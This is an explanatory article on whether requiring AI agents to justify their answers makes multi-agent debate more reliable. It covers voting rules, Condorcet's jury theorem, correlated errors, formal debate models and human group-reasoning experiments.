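# Requiring AI agents to justify their positions: does it make groups of agents more reliable?

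## What it means to require agents to justify their positions

A justification requirement is a rule for groups of AI agents working on the same question. Under this rule, an agent's answer counts only if the agent also gives reasons that others can read. An agent's position is the answer or course of action it proposes. Its justification is the supporting text, which may be reasoning steps, evidence, a critique of another answer or a formal proof. Whether the rule makes the group more reliable depends a good deal on what happens to the justifications after the agents write them.

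Most of these AI agents run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent as a system that uses tools such as memory and a web browser to pursue goals, often set by a user in ordinary language. In experiments on group decisions, an agent is often only one copy of a model, a prompt and the messages so far.

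Running several agents on one question makes sense because they do not always give the same answer. A model usually picks its words partly by chance, and different models have different weak spots. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, even with randomness set to its minimum. If wrong answers vary while the right one recurs, choosing the most common answer removes some errors. Disagreement is also an easily obtained warning that a question is hard. A designer can settle the disagreement by counting the answers, letting the agents exchange messages and revise, or asking an outside reader to decide.

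### One sum under four procedures

Take 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12, an expression that Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, put to copies of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's chat model of the time. The correct value is −122. Suppose that three agents reply like this:

| Agent | Position | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A | 142 | 23 × 6 = 138. Then 24 − 24 = 0, and 0 × 12 = 0. So 4 + 138 = 142. |
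| B | 142 | The two 24s cancel, which leaves 4 + 23 × 6 = 142. |
| C | −122 | 23 × 6 = 138 and 24 × 12 = 288. So 4 + 138 + 24 − 288 = −122. |

A and B have made the same slip, subtracting before multiplying.

In a majority vote, the agents don't send each other anything. The program that runs the group collects their answers, 142, 142 and −122, and returns the most common one, 142. Nobody reads the justifications the agents wrote.

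Debate adds at least one more round, in which every agent reads the others' responses and may revise its own. With answer-only messages, agent C gets the question again, along with its previous answer, −122, the other two agents' answers, both 142, and a request to reconsider. Agent A gets the same message with its own answer, 142, and the others' answers, 142 and −122. C's message shows that it is outnumbered but not why the others disagree. C may redo the sum and keep its answer, or it may switch to 142, which would make the group unanimous and wrong. A could redo the sum too, but the two-to-one majority on its side gives it little reason to.

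Debate with full justifications sends those same messages plus the text in the right-hand column of the table. Agent A can see that C has 24 × 12 = 288 where its own working had 0 × 12 = 0, so it has a specific step to check. If A and B both check it, the final vote returns −122. But they may not, and C is reading two explanations that support each other. The wording of the prompt also matters. Hao and colleagues remind each agent of its earlier answer but not its earlier reasoning, so an agent in their experiment would read its peers' working without seeing its own.

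The real exchange went well. One GPT-3.5 copy answered −244 with no working, and the other answered −122 and wrote out both products. After one round, the first copy repeated the products and changed its answer to −122. We can't tell from one transcript whether it changed its answer because of the working, or would have done so after just seeing a different answer or trying again.

The fourth procedure adds an arbiter, an agent or person outside the exchange who reads the positions and justifications and decides. The arbiter receives the question and the whole table and is told to pick the correct answer. It can check the one disputed step and return −122 against the majority, or simply adopt the majority's answer, 142. The debate prompts in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) also require the arbiter to summarize its reasons for the side it supports. The same prompts tell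 the second debater that it disagrees before it has said anything, so it has to justify a position it was assigned.

Models now get most sums like this one right. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small, freely downloadable models, which got about 91% of similar expressions right without help from peers. The sum stands in for harder questions, where the bad step is less obvious.

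### Origins, and what designers usually choose

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two agents state their answers, then take turns making short statements to win over a human judge. They intended it for training systems whose answers the judge could not check unaided, and it rests on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Du and colleagues (2023) used no judge. In their main experiments, three copies of one model answered a question, read each other's responses and revised their own, and the aim was simply to get a better answer. MIT News' *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models* (2023) describes the process as ending in a majority vote.

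Researchers use "debate" to mean two things, which causes confusion. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) separates debate for oversight, where a judge uses competing arguments, from debate for answer generation, where the debaters improve their joint output. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other, because an argument can help a judge without persuading the opponent.

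For how often designers use each procedure, the best count comes from Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a survey of 141 studies that describe 151 distinct designs. Its literature searches ended in July 2025, so the newest work is missing. The group itself decides in 52.3% of the designs and a judge in 39.1%. Another 4.0% combine the two, usually by calling in a judge when the group is stuck, and the remainder use other arrangements, such as leaving the decision to the user. For the 97 designs with an explicit rule for reaching the final answer, the survey gives this breakdown:

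| Rule for the final answer | Share of 97 designs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.4% |
| Consensus (agents talk until all agree) | 20.6% |
| A judge evaluates the arguments | 13.4% |
| Scoring or ranking of answers | 10.3% |
| Weighted vote | 5.2% |
| Average of numerical answers | 4.1% |

An earlier review, *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025), also lists majority vote, a judge and consensus as the three main methods.

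The survey also reports that agents pass their messages on word for word in 86.1% of all designs, so in most designs they can read whatever reasons their peers have written. But the most common ending in the table is a count of answers, in which an answer counts the same whether the reasons for it are good or bad. A peer's justification can then affect the result only by changing some agent's answer before the count. Motger and colleagues say that the field settled on its usual pattern by convention rather than by systematic comparison, so the pattern's popularity is not evidence that it works better.

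### Four routes from a rule to a better decision

Requiring an agent to justify its position could improve the agent's own answer. If it must set out its steps before it answers, it may avoid errors it would make by answering immediately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress on complex problems to explicit intermediate steps, known as chains of thought. But reasons that an agent writes after its answer cannot have helped produce it. Many current models already write out their steps, so requiring them to do so may add little.

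A justification could also influence the agents that read it, for better or worse. Du and colleagues give an example of harmful influence. Two copies of GPT-3.5 were asked for the true size of a concert audience, given that a concertgoer's report of 48 overstated it by 20%. One correctly calculated 40, while the other subtracted 20% from 48 and got 38.4. In the next round, the first copy called the other's answer incorrect, but then repeated the other's calculation and adopted 38.4. Both copies gave 38 as their final answer.

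Reading a peer's message can also make an agent less likely to work out its answer in writing. In experiments on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that when an agent changes its answer after a peer's message, the new answer is often fixed before the agent writes any reasoning. The reasoning it then writes looks more like an elaboration of the decision than the way the agent reached it.

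A justification gives an arbiter something to check, but how much depends on its content. "24 × 12 = 288" can be checked in seconds. For one of their experiments, Hao and colleagues wrote explanations that can't be checked at all, such as "This option fits the overall context of the question." That sentence would satisfy a rule that requires only some accompanying text.

The last route is to give a later auditor a record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes guidance that developers should log an agent's reasoning traces along with its inputs and actions, including the plans it rejected. The log can help people reconstruct a failure, though it doesn't improve the answer at hand. It helps only to the extent that the justifications are faithful, meaning that they reflect what really produced the answer.

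An experiment rarely tests all of this at once. Comparing answer-only messages with full justifications tests whether reading justifications helps, but not whether writing them does, because the agents may write out their reasoning in both conditions. A null result would not show that writing reasons is useless.

### What "reliable" means for a group

Collective reliability has four components. Most studies report accuracy, the share of questions the group gets right. The other three are how well the group avoids shared errors, how strongly its agreement indicates that an answer is correct, and how well it resists the influence of a mistaken or dishonest member. Studies usually measure shared error by wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all agents agree on an incorrect answer.

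Discussion can make a group more accurate while making its agreement less informative. Suppose that three agents answer 100 questions. Before any discussion, the majority is right on 80. All three agree on 60 questions and are right on 57 of those, so a user who sees unanimity can be 95% confident in the answer. After discussion, the group is right on 82 questions but agrees on all 100. Accuracy has risen by two percentage points, but the share of questions on which the agents are unanimous and wrong has risen from 3% to 18%. The user can no longer use disagreement to choose which answers to double-check, so a user who had planned to send the disputed questions to a human expert is worse off.

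The worry has some basis in the transcripts. Du and colleagues found that their debates typically converged on one answer, sometimes a wrong one, which the models then confidently affirmed. Stated agreement can also be a product of the instructions. Qian ran committees of 2026 models (three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, plus Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling) on opinion questions that have no correct answer. When told to seek common ground, agents reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies, depending on the committee, compared with 10–19% when told to stress-test the other position. Agents chose the same option at the end as at the start in over 90% of comparisons.

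### Two controls for a fair test

Three agents that debate for three rounds produce nine responses. If a study compares them with a vote among three responses, the debate gets three times as many attempts, and any gain may come from the extra attempts alone. A fair comparison uses a vote among nine responses. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) was early to make this point when it reexamined Du and colleagues' method. Debate did slightly better than a vote with the same number of agents, but clearly worse than a vote with the same number of responses.

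Ferreira and colleagues therefore compare a debate among three agents over three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. Even this comparison favors debate. The two procedures generated almost the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) because each agent had to reread its peers' answers every round. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) therefore counts reading and reasoning against the same token budget, which seems right for anyone who pays for both.

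The other control is self-revision, in which the agents reconsider as often as they would in debate but never see a peer's answers. Hao and colleagues found that, on the questions where their GPT-4o copies disagreed, 37% of the individual answers changed when the agents merely had to reconsider. Without this control, researchers would have attributed all those changes to the discussion.

The rate varies with the model and the wording of the request, so no single figure can be subtracted from every result. On the same benchmark, it was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider. The control therefore has to use the same model as the debate and, as nearly as possible, the same instruction. The instructions can't always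 match exactly. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), which compares debate with isolated self-correction, includes a warning to debaters that their peers "may be wrong", which doesn't apply to an agent with no peers.

A gain that survives both controls must come from something the agents told each other. To attribute it to the justifications in particular, a study also needs the answer-only condition. Full justifications take many more tokens. Averaged over all 4,900 of Hao and colleagues' questions, debate with full justifications used 7,019 tokens per question, compared with 4,522 for answer-only debate and 4,469 for self-revision.

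## Formal models of when reasons add to votes

A vote that ignores everyone's reasons can already make a group more accurate than its members. Reading justifications is worth the extra tokens only if they supply something the vote count doesn't. Formal models can show what would have to be true for agents to gain anything from each other's reasons, though they can't measure how much real agents gain.

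### What counting achieves by itself

The standard argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), he used it to argue that a decision is more likely to be correct when more people take part. The theorem assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two answers, and that each voter independently picks the right one with the same probability p, which is above one half. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

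If three agents are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such agents, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with nine, 90.1%. If each agent is right less than half the time, voting makes the group less reliable than a single agent. For example, when three agents are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

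Those figures give a group's accuracy before its votes are known. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for its accuracy once they are known. A majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), so only the size of the lead matters. Fourteen advisers with p = 0.7 are right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8–6. Three such advisers are right 92.7% of the time when they are unanimous and exactly 70% of the time when they split 2–1, the same as a single adviser. A group therefore has the most to gain from considering something besides the count when its members disagree.

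The theorem still holds under some changes to its assumptions. Voters can differ in accuracy. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives an example, based on a theorem by Hoeffding, of three jurors whose chances of being right are 100%, 100% and 10%. Their average is also 70%, and their majority is never wrong. There can also be more than two answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a version for any number of options, in which the right answer only has to be the most likely one, even if its probability is well under one half. The guarantee is loose, though. With four options and a 20-point lead for the right answer, it doesn't apply until the group has more than 100 agents.

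### How shared errors shrink the group

Independence is the assumption that matters most for AI agents. Suppose that the errors of any two agents have correlation r, where 0 means that one agent's mistake gives no hint of another's, and 1 means that they always fail together. The share of agents that are right varies from question to question. With n independent agents, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. A group of independent agents would have the same variance if it had only

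n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

members, and this is the effective number of voters. Three agents with r = 0.9 count as 3 / 2.8 = 1.07 voters. Adding agents hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.11 here.

Three agents have a correlation of 0.9 if, for example, they all give one shared answer on 90% of questions and answer independently on the rest. If each is still right 70% of the time, the majority is right on 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 78.4% = 70.8% of questions, barely better than one agent. All three agree on a wrong answer 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for independent agents. A user who sees all three agree should be 71% confident in their answer, down from 93% if they were independent.

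The formula is an approximation. *TRACE* (2026) notes that it assumes equal correlation between every pair, and that applying the argument to debates among language models is a modeling assumption. The formula also matches only the variance. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) combines it with a bell curve to estimate majority accuracy. For the three agents above, that method gives about 67%, which is lower than a single agent's accuracy, because the bell curve is too crude for groups this small. But the equal-correlation assumption made little difference for one real panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated that nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o (released in 2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released in 2025), were worth 2.18 voters, and a method without that assumption gave 2.16.

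When copies of a single model answer the same question, their first answers are independent because each copy draws its words separately. Across questions, their errors are correlated because all the copies are more likely to err on the same ones. A vote among very many copies returns the model's most common answer, so its accuracy settles at the share of questions on which that answer is right. Higher accuracy requires something that can change the most common answer.

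Discussion might make individual agents more accurate, but it also makes their votes less independent. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists deliberation among the causes of correlated votes, along with common sources of information and strategic voting. Discussion therefore makes the group more reliable only if the gain in individual accuracy outweighs the loss of independence.

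### Debate among agents that only count

Choi and colleagues modeled debate among identical agents that all see each other's answers. Their model uses a Dirichlet distribution, but an urn of balls gives the same results. Each agent has an urn with one color of ball per answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that color's share of the balls. After every round, the agent adds one ball of the matching color for each answer it saw, including its own.

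Let three agents start with ten balls each, seven of them for the right answer. Each agent is then right with probability 70%. After one round, every urn holds 13 balls, and there are four possible results:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Right answer's new share of the urn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 10/13 = 76.9% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 7/13 = 53.8% |

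Weighting each share by its probability gives an average of exactly 70%. This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Suppose an agent has S balls, a fraction p of them for the right answer, and sees m answers that are each right with probability p. It then has S + m balls, of which Sp + mp are expected to be for the right answer, and that fraction is again p. The same holds for every later round. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale, and Choi and colleagues prove that each agent's belief in the right answer is one. Debate can therefore raise or lower belief in the right answer within an individual group, but it doesn't change the average across groups.

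The theorem concerns each agent's belief, while users care about the final vote. In the same example, the majority of the three agents is right 78.4% of the time before they talk and 78.0% of the time if they vote again after one round. If each agent's initial belief has the weight of one ball instead of ten, so that its peers' answers outweigh it, the figure drops to 74.5%. Individual accuracy hasn't changed, but all three agents have updated on the same lucky or unlucky sample, and unlucky samples lower the majority's accuracy more than lucky ones raise it.

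The proof assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, including itself. This is always true of identical agents that all see one another, but it may not be true of agents arranged in a line. In Choi and colleagues' example, three agents in a line each start with a belief of 50% and the weight of two balls, and only the agent at one end answers correctly. Their beliefs become 50%, 40% and 25% along the line. The middle agent's belief no longer matches the average of 38%, so the theorem no longer applies to it. When fully connected agents start with different beliefs, their pooled belief is still a martingale if they all hold their beliefs with equal weight.

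The theorem also assumes that reasons have no effect, which matters more for justification requirements. The model represents each response as one ball, so a careful derivation and a bare guess have exactly the same effect. The theorem therefore can't be evidence that reasons have no effect. In the accompanying experiments, each agent did read its peers' full responses, including the reasoning. Choi and colleagues found that average accuracy was "essentially flat" from round to round, as a martingale would be, but it would also be flat if good reasons and misleading ones canceled out.

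*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the model so that an agent also adds balls according to its own assessment of what it has read, which is called private critique. Suppose that each agent in the example adds three such balls. If on average 2.1 of them (70%) go to the right answer, the expected belief stays at 70%. If 2.7 do, it rises to (7 + 2.1 + 2.7)/16 = 73.8%, and if only 1.5 do, it falls to 66.3%. So reading reasons helps on average exactly when the reader's assessment favors the truth more strongly than the reader's belief already did. An agent that is right 70% of the time but judges arguments correctly only 60% of the time would be more accurate if it ignored them.

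Even with a steady advantage of this kind, the gain that Liu and colleagues can guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because each new batch of balls goes into a fuller urn and changes the proportions less. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which reduces the effective number of voters. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then stall or decline. Confidence scores can help too. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs also drift toward the correct answer if agents attach confidence scores that track correctness and their peers weight the answers accordingly.

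### Debate in which a response is evidence

Another family of models assumes that a response reveals how the agent that wrote it understood the question. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) calls this understanding a latent concept. In this model, an agent reads its peers' responses, considers how likely each concept makes them, updates its belief in each concept by Bayes' rule, and answers accordingly.

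The arithmetic problem from the previous section shows how this differs from counting votes. Let one concept be the correct order of operations, which led agent C to −122, and the other the mistaken order, which led A and B to 142. Suppose a reader starts out undecided and sees only the answers, and each answer is three times as likely under the concept that leads to it (the likelihood ratios in this example are invented). The odds for the correct order are then 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%, so the reader sides with the majority. Now suppose the reader sees C's working, and such working is 20 times as likely from an agent using the correct order. If A's and B's explanations carry no more weight than their answers did, the odds become 20 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 20/9, a probability of 69%, so C's justification outweighs the two votes for 142.

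Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used this framework in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* to argue that debate is more accurate than a majority vote on the opening answers. They assume that agents who hold the true concept are more likely to answer correctly, that the question itself fits the true concept best, and that no agent has ruled out the true concept beforehand. They also assume that responses are independent once the concept is fixed, and that at least one opening response is a "seed," meaning that it is more probable under the true concept than under any other.

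*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares this result with the martingale theorem and concludes that the two are compatible. Choi and colleagues assume symmetry between an agent and its neighbors, whereas Hu and colleagues assume a correct seed. These assumptions are the right ones to compare, but the models differ mainly because Hu and colleagues' agents can recognize a correct response as better evidence than a wrong one, an ability that Choi and colleagues leave out. The presence of a correct answer can't be the whole difference, since an urn model can also contain one, and it adds one ball like any other answer.

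Hu and colleagues' theorem also doesn't establish that debate beats the opening vote. At most, it shows that debate raises the average agent's accuracy. Their proof puts the vote's accuracy at no more than the agents' average accuracy plus a small error term, but by the jury theorem a vote can be much more accurate than the average agent. The gap is 8.4 percentage points for three independent agents who are each right 70% of the time and 20 points for nine, and it grows with the size of the group.

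A seed doesn't guarantee even that much. If C's working were only five times as likely under the correct order, the odds would be 5/9 and the reader's belief would fall from 50% to 36%, even with a seed present. Three uninformative responses would have done less harm. The theorem can also fail in practice. On the BIG-Bench questions in Hu and colleagues' own tests, copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, scored 74.0% after debate and 81.8% by majority vote.

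Estornell and Liu reached more pessimistic conclusions from the same starting point. When all the agents are copies of one model, the chance that another round changes the leading concept approaches zero as the group grows. Agents may also share a misconception, meaning that a false concept seems to them to explain most questions of a certain type better than the true one. Expected accuracy then falls with each additional agent that shares the misconception. Adding more models is unlikely to help if they learned the misconception from similar training data.

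All of these models treat responses as separate pieces of evidence in every round. That is hard to defend after the first round, because one agent's message may partly restate another's. Experiments are needed to test whether a language model weighs a peer's reasoning by how likely a mistaken agent would have been to write it. A fluent but wrong justification is dangerous because it looks like something only a correct agent would produce.

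### Where a gain over voting has to come from

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, avoid assumptions about how agents think by sorting the questions according to what happened before the debate. On some questions, the vote was already right. On others, it was wrong although at least one agent had the right answer, and the share of questions in this group is the recoverable headroom. On the rest, no agent had the right answer. A debate can gain on the last two groups and lose on the first, so:

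gain over voting = headroom × recovery rate + share with no right proposal × rate of newly found answers − share the vote gets right × damage rate

Here is an invented case in which the vote is right on 76% of questions:

| Before the debate | Share of questions | Effect of the debate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote wrong, but some agent right | 10% | Recovers 40% of them | +4.00 points |
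| No agent right | 14% | Finds the answer to 2% of them | +0.28 points |
| Vote right | 76% | Spoils 4% of them | −3.04 points |

The net gain is about 1.2 points. If the debate spoils 6% of the correct votes instead of 4%, the loss in the last row rises to 4.56 points and the group ends up about 0.3 points worse off than with a vote alone. The break-even damage rate is 5.6%. A debate that rescues two in five of the overlooked answers can still be a net loss because there are more than seven times as many answers to spoil as to rescue. That imbalance grows as the vote gets better. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, with four variants of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model from 2025, the debate recovered 5.33 points, gained 0.67 from newly found answers and lost 2.00.

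The formula is an identity, so it holds for any procedure that follows the first vote, including an arbiter's decision or self-revision. For the same reason, it makes no predictions. The rates have to be measured, and they can change with the model, the task and the prompt. The formula does show where justifications could matter. Reading them can't create headroom, which depends on the answers agents gave before reading anything, but it can raise the recovery rate. It can also raise the damage rate if agents with the right answer read a persuasive wrong argument.

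Zhao and colleagues work out how strong the evidence must be for recovery, in which a correct minority answer overtakes a wrong majority answer. In their model, each answer starts with a score that combines the number of agents who proposed it with the reader's prior leaning toward it. Evidence from checking the justifications adds to this score in the same units as votes. The correct answer overtakes the wrong one only if its advantage in checked evidence is larger than the wrong answer's combined advantage in votes and prior leaning.

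Suppose an arbiter must choose between 142, which has two votes, and the correct answer, −122, which has one. The arbiter's prior leaning counts as two more votes, split 60–40 in favor of 142. The scores are then 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 for 142 and 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 for −122, so −122 wins only if checking the justifications adds over 1.4 more to its score than to 142's. If checking adds 2.0 to −122 and 0.5 to 142, the difference is 1.5 and −122 wins by 3.8 to 3.7. If the explanations for 142 look slightly more convincing and add 0.8, the difference is 1.2 and −122 loses by 3.8 to 4.0. Even then, the justifications raise −122's share of the total score from 36% to 49%, so they move the arbiter toward the correct answer without changing its verdict.

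Zhao and colleagues present the evidence score as an accounting device, not as a quantity that a language model stores. The score records how much a justification swayed the reader, so what their model calls "verification" can occur without the reader checking anything.

### Passing on arguments instead of beliefs

The models so far treat a justification as extra weight on an answer, but readers can also use justifications to see what an answer rests on and, in particular, whether two agents are relying on the same thing. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) introduces NormAN, a simulation framework built around this idea. NormAN's agents try to work out whether a hypothesis is true. Each starts with some items of evidence, calculates a probability by Bayes' rule, and passes items of evidence to its neighbors, whereas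 agents in most earlier simulations passed on a single opinion.

In a small example, agents A and B have both read the same report, which divides the odds of the hypothesis by three. C has read an independent report, which multiplies them by five. Starting from even odds, A and B each give the hypothesis a probability of 25%, and C gives it 83%. A majority vote rejects it. If the agents share only these probabilities and treat them as independent, the combined odds are 1/3 × 1/3 × 5 = 5/9, a probability of 36%, so they still reject it. If they share the reports, they can see that A and B read the same one and count it only once. The odds are then 1/3 × 5 = 5/3, a probability of 63%, and the group accepts the hypothesis.

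For this to work, the agents only had to notice a duplicate, not become better judges of evidence. This is perhaps the strongest theoretical argument for requiring justifications, because it deals directly with correlated errors, which counting votes cannot reveal. It also suggests that a justification should identify its sources, since even a well-written one would hide the duplicate if it didn't mention the report.

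The result depends on what agents choose to share. NormAN allows different rules for this, including one under which an agent shares the item of evidence that best supports its current view. A majority can then fill the discussion with evidence for its own side, while evidence against it goes unmentioned, including some that its own members hold. This can mislead even agents that reason perfectly about the evidence they receive.

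NormAN's agents have advantages that language models may lack. They know how each item of evidence bears on the hypothesis, recognize items they have seen before, never invent evidence, and don't lose track of it as the discussion gets longer. Two language models can describe the same report in different words, so that it looks like two reports, and a model can cite a report that doesn't exist. We can't learn from the simulation how often real agents fail in these ways.

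### When the reasons and the answer get different majorities

Collecting reasons creates another difficulty, even if every agent is honest and consistent. Imagine three agents deciding whether a company should pay an invoice. They agree that it should pay only if the invoice is genuine and the goods have arrived.

| Agent | Is the invoice genuine? | Have the goods arrived? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
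| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a group of agents agrees that a company should pay an invoice exactly when the invoice is genuine and the goods have arrived. Most agents think that the invoice is genuine, most think that the goods have arrived, and most think that the company shouldn't pay. Each agent's judgments can be consistent even though the majority judgments contradict each other. This is called the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond simple majority voting. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgments, treats all members equally and treats all the linked propositions in the same way.

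A group that votes only on the answer declines to pay without discovering this problem. Once the agents have to give their reasons, the designer must decide whether the majority on the answer or the majorities on the reasons should prevail, and neither is always more accurate. Suppose that each agent judges each of the two facts correctly 70% of the time, independently. If the invoice is genuine and the goods have arrived, voting on the facts leads to the right decision 61% of the time and voting on the answer only 49% of the time. If just one of the facts holds, voting on the answer is better, by 89% to 83%, partly because agents that misjudge both facts still vote correctly not to pay. A company that worries more about paying fake invoices than about late payments might therefore prefer to have the agents vote on the answer.

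The dilemma also assumes that agents agree on which facts matter and on how those facts determine the answer, which is rare in free text. Two language models may reach the same answer from premises that hardly overlap, and then there is no majority on the reasons unless the protocol tells every agent which questions to address. Even then, a vote on the premises helps only to the extent that the premises an agent lists are connected to the answer it would have given anyway.

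## Experiments with human groups

In the models, agents gain from reading each other's justifications only if they are better at judging reasons than at finding the answer themselves. Psychologists tested people for this ability long before anyone had language models debate. People show it more on some problems than on others, and it depends a lot on whether the right answer comes with an argument the rest of the group can check.

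### Problems with a provable answer

In the Wason selection task, a standard reasoning test, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but few people choose the 7. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil had people discuss the task in small groups, and 70–80% of them solved it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, put the usual success rate for people working alone at 10–20%. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, found a smaller gain, from 9% for individuals to 50% for groups.

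Researchers in the tradition of the psychologist Patrick Laughlin call this pattern "truth wins", meaning that if one member understands the problem, the group adopts that member's answer. In the formula for gains over voting, the recovery rate is then close to 100% and the damage rate close to zero. Laughlin and Alan Ellis argued in 1986 that this pattern requires a problem whose answer people can demonstrate in words or mathematics, and a member with the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

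The same pattern would appear if groups simply followed their most confident member and that member was usually right. Trouche and colleagues therefore tested arguments with the signs of confidence removed. They gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles, including this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? (It costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10.) After answering, each student read a printed argument from an earlier participant, without phrases like "it's obvious." Students with the wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right one, while none switched from the right answer in the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

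A larger online experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul is married and is looking at Linda. Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of the 166 people who had given this wrong answer, 65 switched to the right one after seeing the argument for it, and 62 of those could then justify it themselves. The more confident half switched about as often as the less confident half.

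To test whether the argument had persuaded people just by sounding clever, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. In this version, "cannot be determined" is correct and the same argument is invalid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly switched after reading it. A similar test would be useful for AI agents because it can show whether they follow an argument or respond to its style.

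The result also held in face-to-face discussion. Among the student groups that Trouche and colleagues analyzed, 11 had a member who started with the right answer, and all 11 adopted it. In four of those groups, the right answer's supporters were not the most confident members. The analysis left out one group that understood the logic but objected that widowers might be neither "married" nor "not married."

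Writing a justification changed far fewer minds than reading one. In pilot studies, around 5% of participants changed their minds while justifying their answers, compared with 39% of those who had answered wrongly and then read the argument about Linda. But the pilot participants had already answered before they began their justifications, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if they had reasoned in writing first.

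### When the better argument loses

On two arithmetic problems, groups of ten-year-olds adopted the right answer in 14 of the 15 cases where a member started with it. On a third, about a stamp collector's trades, they did so in only 8 of 13. The children who solved the third problem also had sound explanations, but Trouche and colleagues suggest that they may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

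Adults can have the same difficulty. In a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs of people solved easy mathematics problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, the pair adopted the wrong answer in 7 of 12 cases. Aramovich and Larson found in 2013 that low confidence can keep the only member with the right answer from mentioning it. Requiring justifications might help there, since everyone would have to speak. It would help AI agents less in a typical debate, because the program already collects an answer from every agent.

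Discussion can also spread an error when nobody in the group has the concepts needed for the right answer. In 1993, Levin and Druyan gave schoolchildren a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, and discussion made their answers worse. Trouche and colleagues point out that the children with the wrong answer may have had the more sensible arguments, given the physics they knew. The children's error resembles the shared misconceptions in Estornell and Liu's model.

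### Seeing answers without reasons

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested whether seeing peers' answers helps people who don't hear the reasons behind them. The 226 students, in 12 groups, first worked alone for about five minutes on the bat-and-ball and Linda problems. Students in six groups then discussed each problem with their neighbors, while those in the other six could look at their neighbors' answers but not talk. Correct answers spread quickly in the discussion groups. In the silent groups, they increased no faster than when people worked alone. In one discussion group, nobody had a correct answer before the discussion, and nobody had one at the end.

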